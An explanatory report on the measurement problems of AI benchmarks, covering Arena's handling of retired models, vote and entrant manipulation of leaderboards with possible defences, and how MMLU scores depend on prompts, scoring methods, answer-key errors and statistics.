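Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models in the study, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. The 205 included about 88 percent of the open-weight models and 80 percent of the proprietary ones.

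A retired model keeps its rating, but that rating comes from votes cast while the model was active. Visitors' requests change over time, and the retired model is not tested on the newer ones. This also affects the ratings of the models it was compared with.

The researchers simulated how a model's departure can distort rankings, using four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second, which became more common as the simulation went on. B's later losses to D counted against it when D stayed to the end, but when D left halfway, B kept the credit for its early wins and ranked higher than it should have. Two of the other models also changed rank.

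Arena's weights can't correct this because they adjust for how often two models met, not when. The researchers chose the win rates in their example to make the problem visible, so the example doesn't show how far any real ranking has moved. The effect is probably small when two current models are compared and both have met many of the same recent opponents. It matters more when a current model is compared with one that left Arena two years ago.

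Arena accepted the complaint about secrecy and promised to mark retired models. Its policy of May 2025 introduced a public list from June 15.

### Manipulation through votes, entrants and requests

The discussion so far has assumed that every vote is an honest opinion. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues studied people who vote to promote a favourite or demote a rival, regardless of the quality of the answers. In an offline copy of the arena without bot protection or other defences, about a thousand such votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers could also identify the model behind an answer more than 95 percent of the time, so hiding the names gives limited protection. They developed countermeasures with the arena's staff, and Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, was a co-author.

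Votes can help a model even in battles it isn't part of. Fleisig and colleagues say Min and colleagues showed this earlier, and explain it through the Borda count, the voting rule that a Bradley–Terry ranking amounts to. In a Borda election, supporters of one candidate can help it by ranking its main rival last, below candidates they like even less. On an arena, a model's supporters can do the same by voting against its main rival whenever that rival is paired with a third model.

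In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues tested this and two other kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public arena votes covering 55 models. They added as many as 10,000 votes, or ten copies of an existing model, and recorded the largest rise each model could achieve.

| What they changed | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Votes, including those on other models | 20 places |
| Entrants | 15 places |
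| Requests | 15 places |
| Entrants and requests together | 45 places |

Dishonest votes could move 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten places. A simpler voting strategy moved models by at most 15 places but worked better near the top, where it could bring any one of 15 models into the first five.

Adding entrants works because of the weakness in the Borda count shown in the earlier three-model example, where adding C put B ahead of A. A newcomer helps a model if it loses to that model more reliably than it loses to the model's rivals, even if the two aren't similar. One model rose from 19th place to fourth, although most gained between one and seven places. Hays and colleagues, whose work Fleisig and colleagues also discuss, found that developers can benefit by submitting copies of their own model.

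This can happen without anyone intending it. Removing whole families of models from the real data changed the order of some of the remaining models, by up to four ranks. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for part of the movement but not all of it.

Changing the requests is harder to call cheating than the other methods, because every vote can be sincere. If a model is unusually good in one language, a large number of extra requests in that language will raise its overall rating. In the simulation, one model rose from 33rd to 18th place this way. Sorting requests by features such as creativity or mathematics, instead of language, raised models by up to 14 places.

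Models rated just below a tight cluster were the easiest to move up the rankings, because a gain of a few points took them past many others. This is a reason to look at rating gaps as well as ranks.

These results are for a leaderboard with 100,000 votes, and the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size. In the simulation, fewer than 2,000 votes were enough to raise a model two or three places. On the text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes, the same proportion would be about 185,000. Arena's smaller specialised leaderboards are easier to manipulate. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change a live ranking, so their results are evidence of a weakness but don't show that anyone has exploited it.

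### Possible defences

In May 2025, LMArena listed the protections it had against false votes: software that detects bots, a daily limit on votes from each network address, and a delay before publishing new rankings so that staff could look for problems. It was also considering optional accounts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest verified accounts, along with checks for people whose votes consistently help one model. Requiring people to log in would probably put off some honest visitors, and a group that spread its votes among many people would still be hard to detect.

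Limiting similar entrants would make it harder to distort the ranking by adding models. Another option is to count wins by strong models for more. Fleisig and colleagues gave the model with the best record full weight, the second half weight, the third a third, and so on. This cut the largest rise from added entrants from 15 places to eight, but the average rise barely changed, from 2.7 places to 2.8. The weighting also alters the ranking when nobody is cheating.

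To handle skewed requests, the researchers propose sorting requests into groups and giving each group a fixed weight. A large number of Hungarian requests would then make the Hungarian results more precise without giving them more weight. Someone would have to choose the groups and their weights, and a group with few votes would add a lot of noise if it counted as much as a large one. But the present method also weights the groups, by how many requests happen to arrive from each, so some choice of weights is unavoidable.

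### Arena's business

Arena sells evaluations to developers and other businesses through AI Evaluations, a service it launched on September 16, 2025 (LMArena, 2025). Constantin (2026) writes that customers get detailed analyses of how models perform with the site's users. According to the company's press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, OpenAI, Google and xAI are among the laboratories that use its evaluations to improve their models.

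The service's annualised revenue was $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Annualised figures project revenue from a short period over twelve months. Constantin reports that customers pay based on usage, so revenue could fall quickly if they ran fewer evaluations. In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million and valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

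This gives Arena a reason to please large developers, although its published rules don't let anyone buy a rating. The effect is more likely to be indirect, because a developer that pays for a detailed account of arena voters' preferences can use it to make its next model more appealing to them. Arena would describe that as helping developers serve people better, which may well be true for users who resemble its voters.

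### The current rules on unreleased models

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions before release if the site has room. Each version gets its own anonymous label and normally stays until it has at least 1,000 votes, but the developer can withdraw it earlier. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and removes the model. It also shares conversations to help the developer improve the model. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20 percent must be between two public models, so up to 80 percent can involve an unreleased one.

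Two of Arena's rules address problems from 2025. If a developer wants a score before a model's public release, it must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs from the tested one, which would cover a case like Llama 4. If Arena tested a model anonymously, it also marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. In May 2025, this applied only when more than ten models had been in testing at the same time, and the label stayed until there were 2,000 new votes. The rule now covers every model tested anonymously, but Arena no longer states how many votes are needed.

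Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested, including abandoned ones, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal, so readers still can't tell whether a new model in first place was its developer's only candidate or the best of thirty.

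## How a five-shot MMLU score is computed

An MMLU score doesn't depend on human votes, but whoever runs the test still has to word the prompt and decide how to identify the model's answer. Two groups can therefore test the same model correctly on the same 14,042 questions and report different scores.

### The prompt

Take the question about the bakery's loan, which would fit the subject "high school macroeconomics". In the format that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, the prompt starts with an instruction line that names the subject. Then come five solved questions from the same subject, the new question, its four options and the word "Answer:". With a made-up solved question and the other four left out, it looks like this:

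> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school macroeconomics.
>
> What does a central bank usually do to slow inflation?
> A. Cut taxes
> B. Print banknotes
> C. Raise interest rates
> D. Fix wages
> Answer: C
>
> A bank lends a bakery money for one year at a fixed interest rate of 4 percent. Over the year prices rise by 7 percent, which neither side expected. Who gains from the surprise?
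> A. The bank, because its interest income rises with prices
> B. The bakery, because it repays with money that buys less
> C. Both, because the loan is worth more at the end of the year
> D. Neither, because the contract fixes the interest rate
> Answer:

The model continues the text from there. The solved questions come from a separate set with five per subject, so the same five precede every question in that subject. These five don't count towards the score.

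### Choosing the model's answer

Suppose the model's probabilities for the next word after the prompt are 30 percent for "B", 22 percent for "D", 6 percent for "A" and 4 percent for "C". Another 35 percent goes to "The", because an answer could also naturally begin with "The bakery".

Letter scoring, the original method, compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. B is the most probable of the four, so the model's answer is scored as correct, even though "The" is more probable than any letter.

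Answer-text scoring compares the full wording of the options. The program multiplies together the probabilities of all the words in an option, each calculated with the earlier words already in place. These made-up figures show how the result can differ:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Words in the option | Probability of the full wording | Average probability per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
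| A | 6% | 9 | 0.6 in a million | 0.20 |
| B | 30% | 10 | 6 in a million | 0.30 |
| C | 4% | 13 | 0.003 in a million | 0.22 |
| D | 22% | 8 | 30 in a million | 0.27 |

D has the most probable wording, so the model now gets the question wrong. Each extra word multiplies the total by a number below one, which favours short options, and D is the shortest. A common correction is to use the average probability per word, shown in the last column (a geometric mean, because the probabilities multiply). This makes B the model's answer again.

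A third method lets the model write an answer and then identifies which option it chose. If the model writes "The bakery gains, since it repays less in real terms", a program that accepts only a single letter as the first word would give no mark. A program that searches for phrases such as "the answer is B" would find no match either. A second language model instructed to identify the chosen option would probably pick B.

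The same model can therefore get the bakery question right or wrong depending on the method. The methods should give different results less often when one option is far more probable than the others.

### From marks to a percentage

The usual score is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, 14,042, so subjects with more questions count for more. The alternative is to calculate the percentage of correct answers for each of the 57 subjects and average those percentages.

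*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) counts 3,153 questions in the 19 science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects and 10,889 in the other 38. A model that gets 70 percent in every subject of the first group and 90 percent in every other subject scores 85.5 percent averaged over questions but 83.3 percent averaged over subjects.

### Why five examples

The examples were included for base models, because after five questions that each end in a single letter, a base model is likely to produce another letter and much less likely to produce a word like "The". The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose each time Hendrycks and colleagues added more examples, from about 37.7 percent with none to 43.9 percent with five.

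An instruction-tuned model needs this less, because the tester can ask for a letter. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) used two sets of mathematics problems to study what examples still do for such models. Their prompt told the models to put the final answer in a box, but standard testing software took the last number in the text as the answer, so it marked some correct answers wrong. Examples raised the scores mainly because the models copied the way the examples ended. Even examples with the question and working blanked out helped, as long as they kept the closing phrase "So the answer is".

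After the researchers corrected the software, strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions generally did at least as well without examples. Older or very small models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did better with examples. The problems required written solutions, so the results may not apply exactly to multiple-choice questions.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, but the five examples show only answer letters, without reasoning. Reasoning can raise a score more than the examples do. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject. Asking for reasoning first raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 81.8 to 89.1 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 59.1 to 65.6 percent, but Qwen2.5 7B gained only one point. A five-shot score without reasoning may be well below what a model can achieve on the same questions.

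### One model, three scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the testing software. Meta had adapted the original code from Berkeley, while the leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, a program from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Hugging Face ran eight models through both, and through a third program, Stanford's HELM. All three used five examples. These are six of the results:

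| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM had the model generate an answer and checked whether it was the correct letter. The Harness compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each made up of the letter and the text that followed it.

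The prompts also differed a little. HELM and the Harness both put "Question:" before each question, but the Harness also added "Choices:" and left out the line naming the subject. Wording probably explains little of the gap, since HELM and the original code also worded their prompts differently and their scores were never more than 2.4 points apart. The Harness's scoring method is the more likely cause.

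LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by almost eight points with the original code but lost by four with the Harness. The Harness also lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of several models that had scored near the guessing rate when scored on answer letters. The scoring method can therefore affect comparisons between small and large models.

Volunteers then changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began recalculating its leaderboard. The original code and HELM both gave the eight models scores about two points higher on average than the Harness did, which is a reason to prefer them if the aim is to show what models can do. But Hugging Face pointed out that the original code helps a model by comparing only the four answer letters, which rules out every other reply.

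### HELM's attempt at a standard

In 2024, Stanford researchers Mai and Liang tried to make the scores comparable by running 25 models themselves. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, they used the same five examples per subject for every model and published every prompt and answer. They scored the letter each model generated, partly because some companies, including Anthropic, did not give outsiders access to their models' probabilities.

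| Model | Developer's score | HELM score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 77.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 56.6% |

All eight closed models in the full list scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by between 1.4 and 5.0 points. Of the 17 open-weight models, all but Mistral 7B scored within two points of the published figure. Claude 2.1 was one point ahead of Qwen1.5 72B in the developers' figures but four points behind it in HELM.

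Some developers of closed models had chosen settings that favoured their own model or had tested internal versions. But the standard prompt may also have suited those models badly. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to reply with only a letter, and Claude 2 accepted prompts only in a conversation format. Using the same prompt for every model may be unfair if the prompt was designed for models that continue text.

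### Finding the answer in free text

When a model answers in free text, the evaluator has to determine which option it chose. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested how much the method for doing this matters, using eight instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts have checked.

The researchers put each question to the models in four ways and compared three methods of scoring. One was letter scoring. Another was a program that looked for 18 patterns, such as "Answer: A" or "correct answer is A". The third was xFinder, a language model trained to pick out the chosen option. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models:

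| Prompt | Letter scoring | Pattern search | xFinder | Answers with no pattern found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about format | 58.3% | 57.8% | 59.7% | 5.5% |
| Reason first, then answer | – | 57.6% | 60.3% | 8.2% |
| Reply only with "Answer:" and a letter | 57.8% | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.6% |
| Five solved examples | 60.5% | 60.3% | 60.7% | 0.8% |

The scoring methods nearly agree in the last two rows, where the prompt keeps answers short. They differ most when models reason before answering. Reasoning seems to bring no benefit over a fixed format when answers are scored by the pattern search, but it raises the score by 2.3 points when they are scored with xFinder. The improvement was largest in science and mathematics.

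Differences of this size can reorder similar models. When the prompt did not specify an answer format, the pattern search ranked Phi-4-mini second, behind Qwen2.5 7B. Phi-4-mini scored 68.0 percent, Llama 3.1 8B 67.3 and Phi-3.5-mini 67.2. On the same answers, xFinder reversed the order of those three, giving Phi-3.5-mini 70.2 percent, Llama 69.1 and Phi-4-mini 68.6.

To see which method was right, four people read a total of 1,000 answers and noted the option chosen in each. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the readers agreed with one another at 98.5. Averaged over the prompts, the larger version of xFinder agreed with them at 95.3 and the pattern search at 92.5, but with reasoning these fell to 89.7 and 84.3. Letter scoring did worst. It agreed with the readers at only 74.7 when the prompt left the format open, so the most probable letter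 was often not the option the model went on to choose.

The readers found 58 answers with no valid choice, 29 of them among the 250 answers with reasoning. Ten of those 29 had hit the length limit, and eleven contradicted themselves. In one answer, the model explained that most of the prehistoric statuettes called Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa".

xFinder rarely noticed such contradictions. Molfese and colleagues prepared 1,000 answers in which the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning, and the larger xFinder flagged 1.9 percent of them as invalid. They also gave it texts that listed the options and said only that one of them was easy to recognise as correct. It should have reported that there was no answer, but it picked an option 59 percent of the time, and 68 percent of those picks were correct. In these cases xFinder was partly answering the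 exam itself, which could earn marks for a model that had not answered.

### Rearranging the question

A person who knows that the bakery gains should still know it if that option moves from B to D. Several studies have made changes like this to test whether models' scores stay the same.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 models on more than 22 variations of the benchmark. Changing the option labels, the position of the correct answer or the scoring method moved some models up or down by as many as eight places in the ranking.

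The position of the correct answer alone had a large effect on scores. On the whole exam without examples, Llama 2 7B scored 41.8 percent. It scored 66.4 percent when the researchers moved every correct answer to A and 23.4 percent when they moved them all to D, so it evidently favoured A. Yi-34B, a stronger model, ranged from 66.2 to 78.1 percent. On the ordinary exam the correct answers are spread over the four letters, so favouring one letter gains marks on some questions and loses them on others.

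Shuffling the answer options moved Yi-6B from third place to ninth. This test used only three subjects, in which the researchers had rewritten options such as "all of the above" that stop making sense when moved. Together the subjects have about 300 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly three points. Many of the rank changes could be due to chance, but Yi-6B's loss of 8.3 points is harder to explain that way.

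Replacing the labels A to D with rare symbols lowered every model's accuracy. Small wording changes, such as removing the subject from the instruction line or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:", had little effect on the rankings.

Using trivial questions, or questions from an unrelated subject, as the five examples also barely changed the rankings. This fits the idea that the examples mainly show the model the format.

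Alzahrani and colleagues report that Mistral 7B's score fell by 19 to 28 points, depending on the letter, when all five examples had the same answer letter. But they seem to have compared scores on three hard subjects with a score on the whole exam. Mistral 7B scored 35 to 43 percent in this test and 39 percent on the same three subjects with no examples, so there may have been no real fall.

### Whether newer models are still sensitive

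Hanna and Feng moved the options through all four positions in turn and counted the questions on which a model chose a different answer in at least one of the four orders. Blind guessing would produce a change on 98 percent of questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
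| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

The total score can be stable even when many answers change, because the gains and losses largely cancel out. A majority vote over the four orders raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by only 0.3 points, Haiku's by 1.0 and Llama's by 2.8. Option order is therefore a bigger problem for someone relying on a single answer than for someone comparing average scores.

Reasoning made GPT-4.1 mini more consistent, reducing the share of changed answers to about 13 percent. With reasoning, Llama stopped favouring particular positions, and its accuracy became nearly equal across the four, but it still changed its answer on 53 percent of questions, as often as before.

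Some of the changes may be unrelated to order, because models run on a company's servers can answer identical requests differently. None of these four models is among today's strongest. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, covers larger models and found that reshuffling the options still affected some leading ones, though it usually affected smaller models more. On one test, reshuffling changed the score of xAI's Grok 4 more than repeating the questions without reshuffling did.

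The effect of wording is less certain. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that earlier studies had mistaken a scoring problem for a weakness of the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompts, some of which labelled the options with numbers instead of letters. The benchmarks included ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but not MMLU.

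When Gemma 2 9B was scored on ARC-Challenge by the probabilities it gave the options, it got anywhere from 25 to 90 percent, depending on the prompt. Guessing would give about 25 percent. When the model wrote out its answer and a second model compared it with the correct one, the average score was 90 percent, with a standard deviation of half a point across prompts. For the four open-weight models, this change in scoring raised the average rank correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

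Wording still made some difference. When people checked the answers to 300 questions, 73 percent of the questions had the same result for all 12 prompts, but only 52 percent did in the hardest set, GPQA Diamond. Scoring also doesn't explain the effect of option order, because Hanna and Feng had the models write their answers too and still found many changes when the options were reordered. Scoring probably accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording, including some of the 4 to 5 percent that Stanford HAI estimates for MMLU. Sensitivity to order seems to be a real property of many models.

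### Sampling error

Even with the prompt and scoring settled, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the exam. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, then

> standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 85 percent on 14,042 questions has a standard error of 0.30 points and a 95 percent interval of about ±0.6 points. For the same score on a subject with only 100 questions, the interval would be ±7 points.

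This interval shows how far the score might differ on another exam of the same size and kind. It doesn't cover repeats of the same test, which should give practically the same score with the same software and settings because letter scoring has no random step.

Generated answers add a second source of error, because the software usually picks words partly at random. Miller recommends answering each question several times and averaging the results. Turning the randomness off also makes the score steadier, but it can change what the test measures. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from one third to 1. The model scores 67 percent on average when it picks answers at random with those chances, but 75 percent when it always gives its more probable answer.

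Researchers have largely reported scores without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a free program for these calculations. When pipelines do calculate standard errors, they are typically 40 to 60 percent too small, according to work by Messing summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Comparing two models on the same questions

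Suppose model A scores 85.0 percent and model B 84.4 percent. If each had answered a separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 0.43 points. The interval around A's lead of 0.6 points would then be ±0.84, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

But both took the same exam, and questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the results question by question:

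| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 80.7% | 4.3% |
| A wrong | 3.7% | 11.3% |

Only the 8 percent of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong can separate them. The standard error of the lead becomes

> √((share with different results − lead²) / n)

With 0.08 for the share and 0.006 for the lead, the standard error is 0.24 points, giving an interval of ±0.47 points. The 0.6-point lead is now larger than its margin of error, without any additional test questions. The improvement is greater when the two models succeed and fail on more of the same questions. Readers can do this calculation only if the tester publishes the result for every question, as HELM does.

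### Questions in the same subject

All the intervals so far assume that the questions are independent. But MMLU's questions cover 57 subjects, and questions within a subject share sources, style and content. A model that knows little about accounting will miss many accounting questions, so we learn less from the hundredth accounting question than from one in a new subject. Paquin and Jain put the effective number of questions closer to 57 than to 14,042.

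Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each subject as a group. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. As a rough estimate for MMLU, if its 57 subjects were all the same size and a model's subject scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the model's overall score would be 10 / √57, or 1.3 points. The 95 percent interval would widen from ±0.6 to ±2.6 points, about as wide as on a test of 730 independent questions.

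The wider interval is right for a claim about academic knowledge in general, where the 57 subjects represent a larger set of subjects. The narrower interval is enough for a claim about these 57 subjects alone.

The tester can also combine pairing and clustering by calculating A's lead over B in each subject and measuring how much it varies between subjects. If the leads have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average lead is 3 / √57, or about 0.4 points, and the interval is ±0.8. A's lead of 0.6 points is smaller than that, so it isn't good evidence that A would do better in subjects the exam leaves out, though it is good evidence that A would do better on more questions from these subjects.

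## What MMLU questions test

A model that scores 90 percent on MMLU picked the answer key's option on nine out of ten questions. Whether this shows that the model knows a great deal, as people usually conclude, depends on how good the key is and on what a model has to do to find the keyed option.

### Errors in the answer key

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects. The experts looked for each question's original source or, if they couldn't find it, for evidence in textbooks and on official websites. They judged whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key named that option. The rechecked questions make up MMLU-Redux, which Molfese and colleagues used to compare scoring methods.

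"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49 percent of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or about 900, are flawed, after adjusting for the number of questions in each subject.

| Flaw | Estimated share of MMLU | Example or typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | An econometrics question refers to an equation 16 that isn't there |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | Two options mean the same thing |
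| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | The key doesn't match the original source |
| No correct option | 0.62% | The correct option disappeared when someone cut five options to four |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | One option became two when software copied the question |

Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of the 100 questions reviewed, including 33 with wrong answer keys. But it has only 166 questions in all, so it accounts for about a tenth of the flawed questions in MMLU. Professional law accounts for about 30 percent because it has 1,534 questions, though only 18 of the 100 reviewed were flawed. Most of those 18 had more than one correct option, perhaps because the exam doesn't make clear which jurisdiction's law applies.

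By a rough calculation, the 6.49 percent estimate has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, mostly because the experts checked so few of the law questions. The estimate also depends on the experts' judgment. Three experts checked the same questions in five of the worst subjects. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement about which questions were flawed ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

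A model that knew everything the exam covers could score anywhere from 93.5 to about 98 percent without having memorised the answer key, because it could still get the mark on some of the 6.5 percent of questions that are flawed. It would lose the marks for the 1.42 percent of questions with a wrong key and for most of the 0.62 percent with no correct option, where it could only guess. But if two options are correct, it will often pick the one in the key, and the intended answer to a badly phrased question may be obvious. A model that had memorised the key could score higher still.

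Gema and colleagues found that models generally did worse on flawed questions, but about as well or better on those in professional law and formal logic. They suggest that the models may have memorised these questions. A simpler explanation is that 11 of the 18 flawed law questions and 9 of the 13 flawed logic questions had more than one correct option. A model that is good at the subject can match the answer key on many of those without having been trained on them.

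Removing the flawed questions changes scores much more clearly than it changes rankings. Ten leading models of the time scored 55 to 60 percent on all the virology questions, but 86 to 93 percent on the sound ones. Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth of the ten to joint first. But there were only 43 sound questions, so the best and worst models were three answers apart.

### Item response theory

A percentage score gives the same credit for an easy question as for a hard one. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. The two-parameter version uses this formula:

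> P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the question as the model's opponent. The table shows how discrimination affects the chance of a correct answer.

| Discrimination | Ability 1 below difficulty | Ability equal to difficulty | Ability 1 above difficulty |
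|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

A question with a discrimination of 0.2 provides little information about which of two models is stronger. A program estimates all the numbers by finding the values that best fit the right and wrong answers.

The formula lets a weak model's chance of success fall towards zero, which ignores lucky guesses. A three-parameter version adds a minimum, c, which is 0.25 for a four-option question:

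> P(correct answer) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Paquin and Jain applied the two-parameter formula to about 14 million answers from 1,000 open-weight models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, each tested on 14,042 questions. The models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. The difficulty estimates barely depended on which models they used. When they split the models at random into two halves and estimated the difficulties separately for each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992.

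The questions that the MMLU-Redux experts flagged were unusually hard. Their average difficulty was 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others, on a scale where the models' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. This makes sense if capable models' answers often differ from a faulty answer key.

### One ability or two

Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures how well a model retrieves facts, and much less how well it reasons. They begin with the exam designers' division between science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and the other subjects. Because 78 percent of the questions are outside STEM, the total score mostly reflects performance on non-STEM subjects. This would matter if a model could be good at one group of subjects and poor at the other.

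The researchers estimated two abilities for each model, one for each group of subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, or 0.977 by a different method. The researchers also hid 5 percent of the answers, about 700,000, and tried to predict them. Using two abilities gave better predictions than using one. The improvement was far too large to be chance, but it raised the probability assigned to a typical hidden answer by a factor of only about 1.0003.

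A correlation of 0.965 is also good support for a single general score, since either ability accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the other. The two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 83.5 percent of the models. Qwen2 72B was one of the exceptions, being 0.88 standard deviations stronger in STEM. Someone considering a model built for mathematics or reasoning should therefore look at its scores by subject.

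The high correlation doesn't prove that there is only one ability, because the models varied so much in size. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and reading skill correlate strongly because both increase with age. Larger models likewise tend to be better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general ability researchers extract from models' test scores is often just a proxy for size.

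Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence test scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model fitted results from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, better than the standard method from psychology did. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the calculation better than a method computer scientists use. Kearns did not analyse MMLU, so STEM and non-STEM abilities might still separate more clearly among language models of similar size.

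### The displaced models

Paquin and Jain also examined using the total score to choose a model for STEM work. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 11 were not in the top 50 on the STEM questions alone, which the paper reports as 22 percent displacement. Only four were not in the top 50 on the non-STEM questions.

But there are only 3,153 STEM questions, and a shorter exam gives a noisier ranking. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with questions chosen at random:

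| Questions used for the second ranking | Top-50 models displaced |
|---|---|
| STEM subjects | 22% |
| Random questions, as many as in STEM | 14.4% on average |
| Random groups of 19 whole subjects | 22.4% on average |

A random set of 3,153 questions would have caused about two thirds of the displacement. The rest could be chance, since random sets displaced at least as many models as the STEM questions did in about 9 percent of trials. Random groups of whole subjects displaced just as many models on average.

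A buyer who cares about certain subjects still has good reason to check the scores for those subjects. But the same is true of almost any 19 subjects, so the displacement is not evidence of a special divide between STEM and the rest. Paquin and Jain present it as a practical drawback of using the total and don't count it as independent evidence for two abilities.

### The evidence from the questions' wording

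Even a clear divide between STEM and the other subjects would not separate reasoning from recall, because the STEM group includes college biology, which requires a lot of memorised facts, and leaves out formal logic, which requires chains of inference.

Paquin and Jain measured nine features of each question's wording, including sentence structure, the density of names and a score for "reasoning depth" based on the chain of conditions and operations in the text. Together, these features explained 3.6 percent of the variation in difficulty. Software that read the whole question, including the answer options, explained only 13 percent. Much of the difficulty must come from the subject matter, which is hard to measure from the wording.

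The paper's main evidence that the exam mixes different abilities is that some question features seemed to affect difficulty differently in STEM than in other subjects. But only one of the nine differences remained significant in the strictest test that allowed for the similarity of questions within a subject. That difference was in the density of names, which went with harder questions in STEM but made no difference elsewhere. Testing all nine differences together in the same strict way gave a marginal result (p = 0.060).

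Stronger models lose slightly more accuracy than weaker ones as STEM questions require more reasoning. The correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity to reasoning depth overstates this effect. Simulated models without this extra sensitivity produced a correlation of −0.90, because weak models already score close to the guessing rate and have little accuracy left to lose.

A small effect remained after the researchers included guessing in the formula. On STEM questions that an average model gets right 80 percent of the time, its accuracy falls to about 75 percent if the questions' reasoning depth rises by one standard deviation. A model one standard deviation stronger, also starting from questions it gets right 80 percent of the time, falls to about 74 percent with the same increase in depth.

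The paper's evidence that MMLU favours retrieval depends on whether the depth score measures reasoning. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems that people had graded for difficulty, the score did not track those grades once the researchers accounted for length. This evidence is therefore weak, although the conclusion could still be right.

### What written reasoning adds

A more direct approach is to let models write out their reasoning and see whether their scores improve. Working through the steps should help with a calculation but not much with remembering who signed a treaty.

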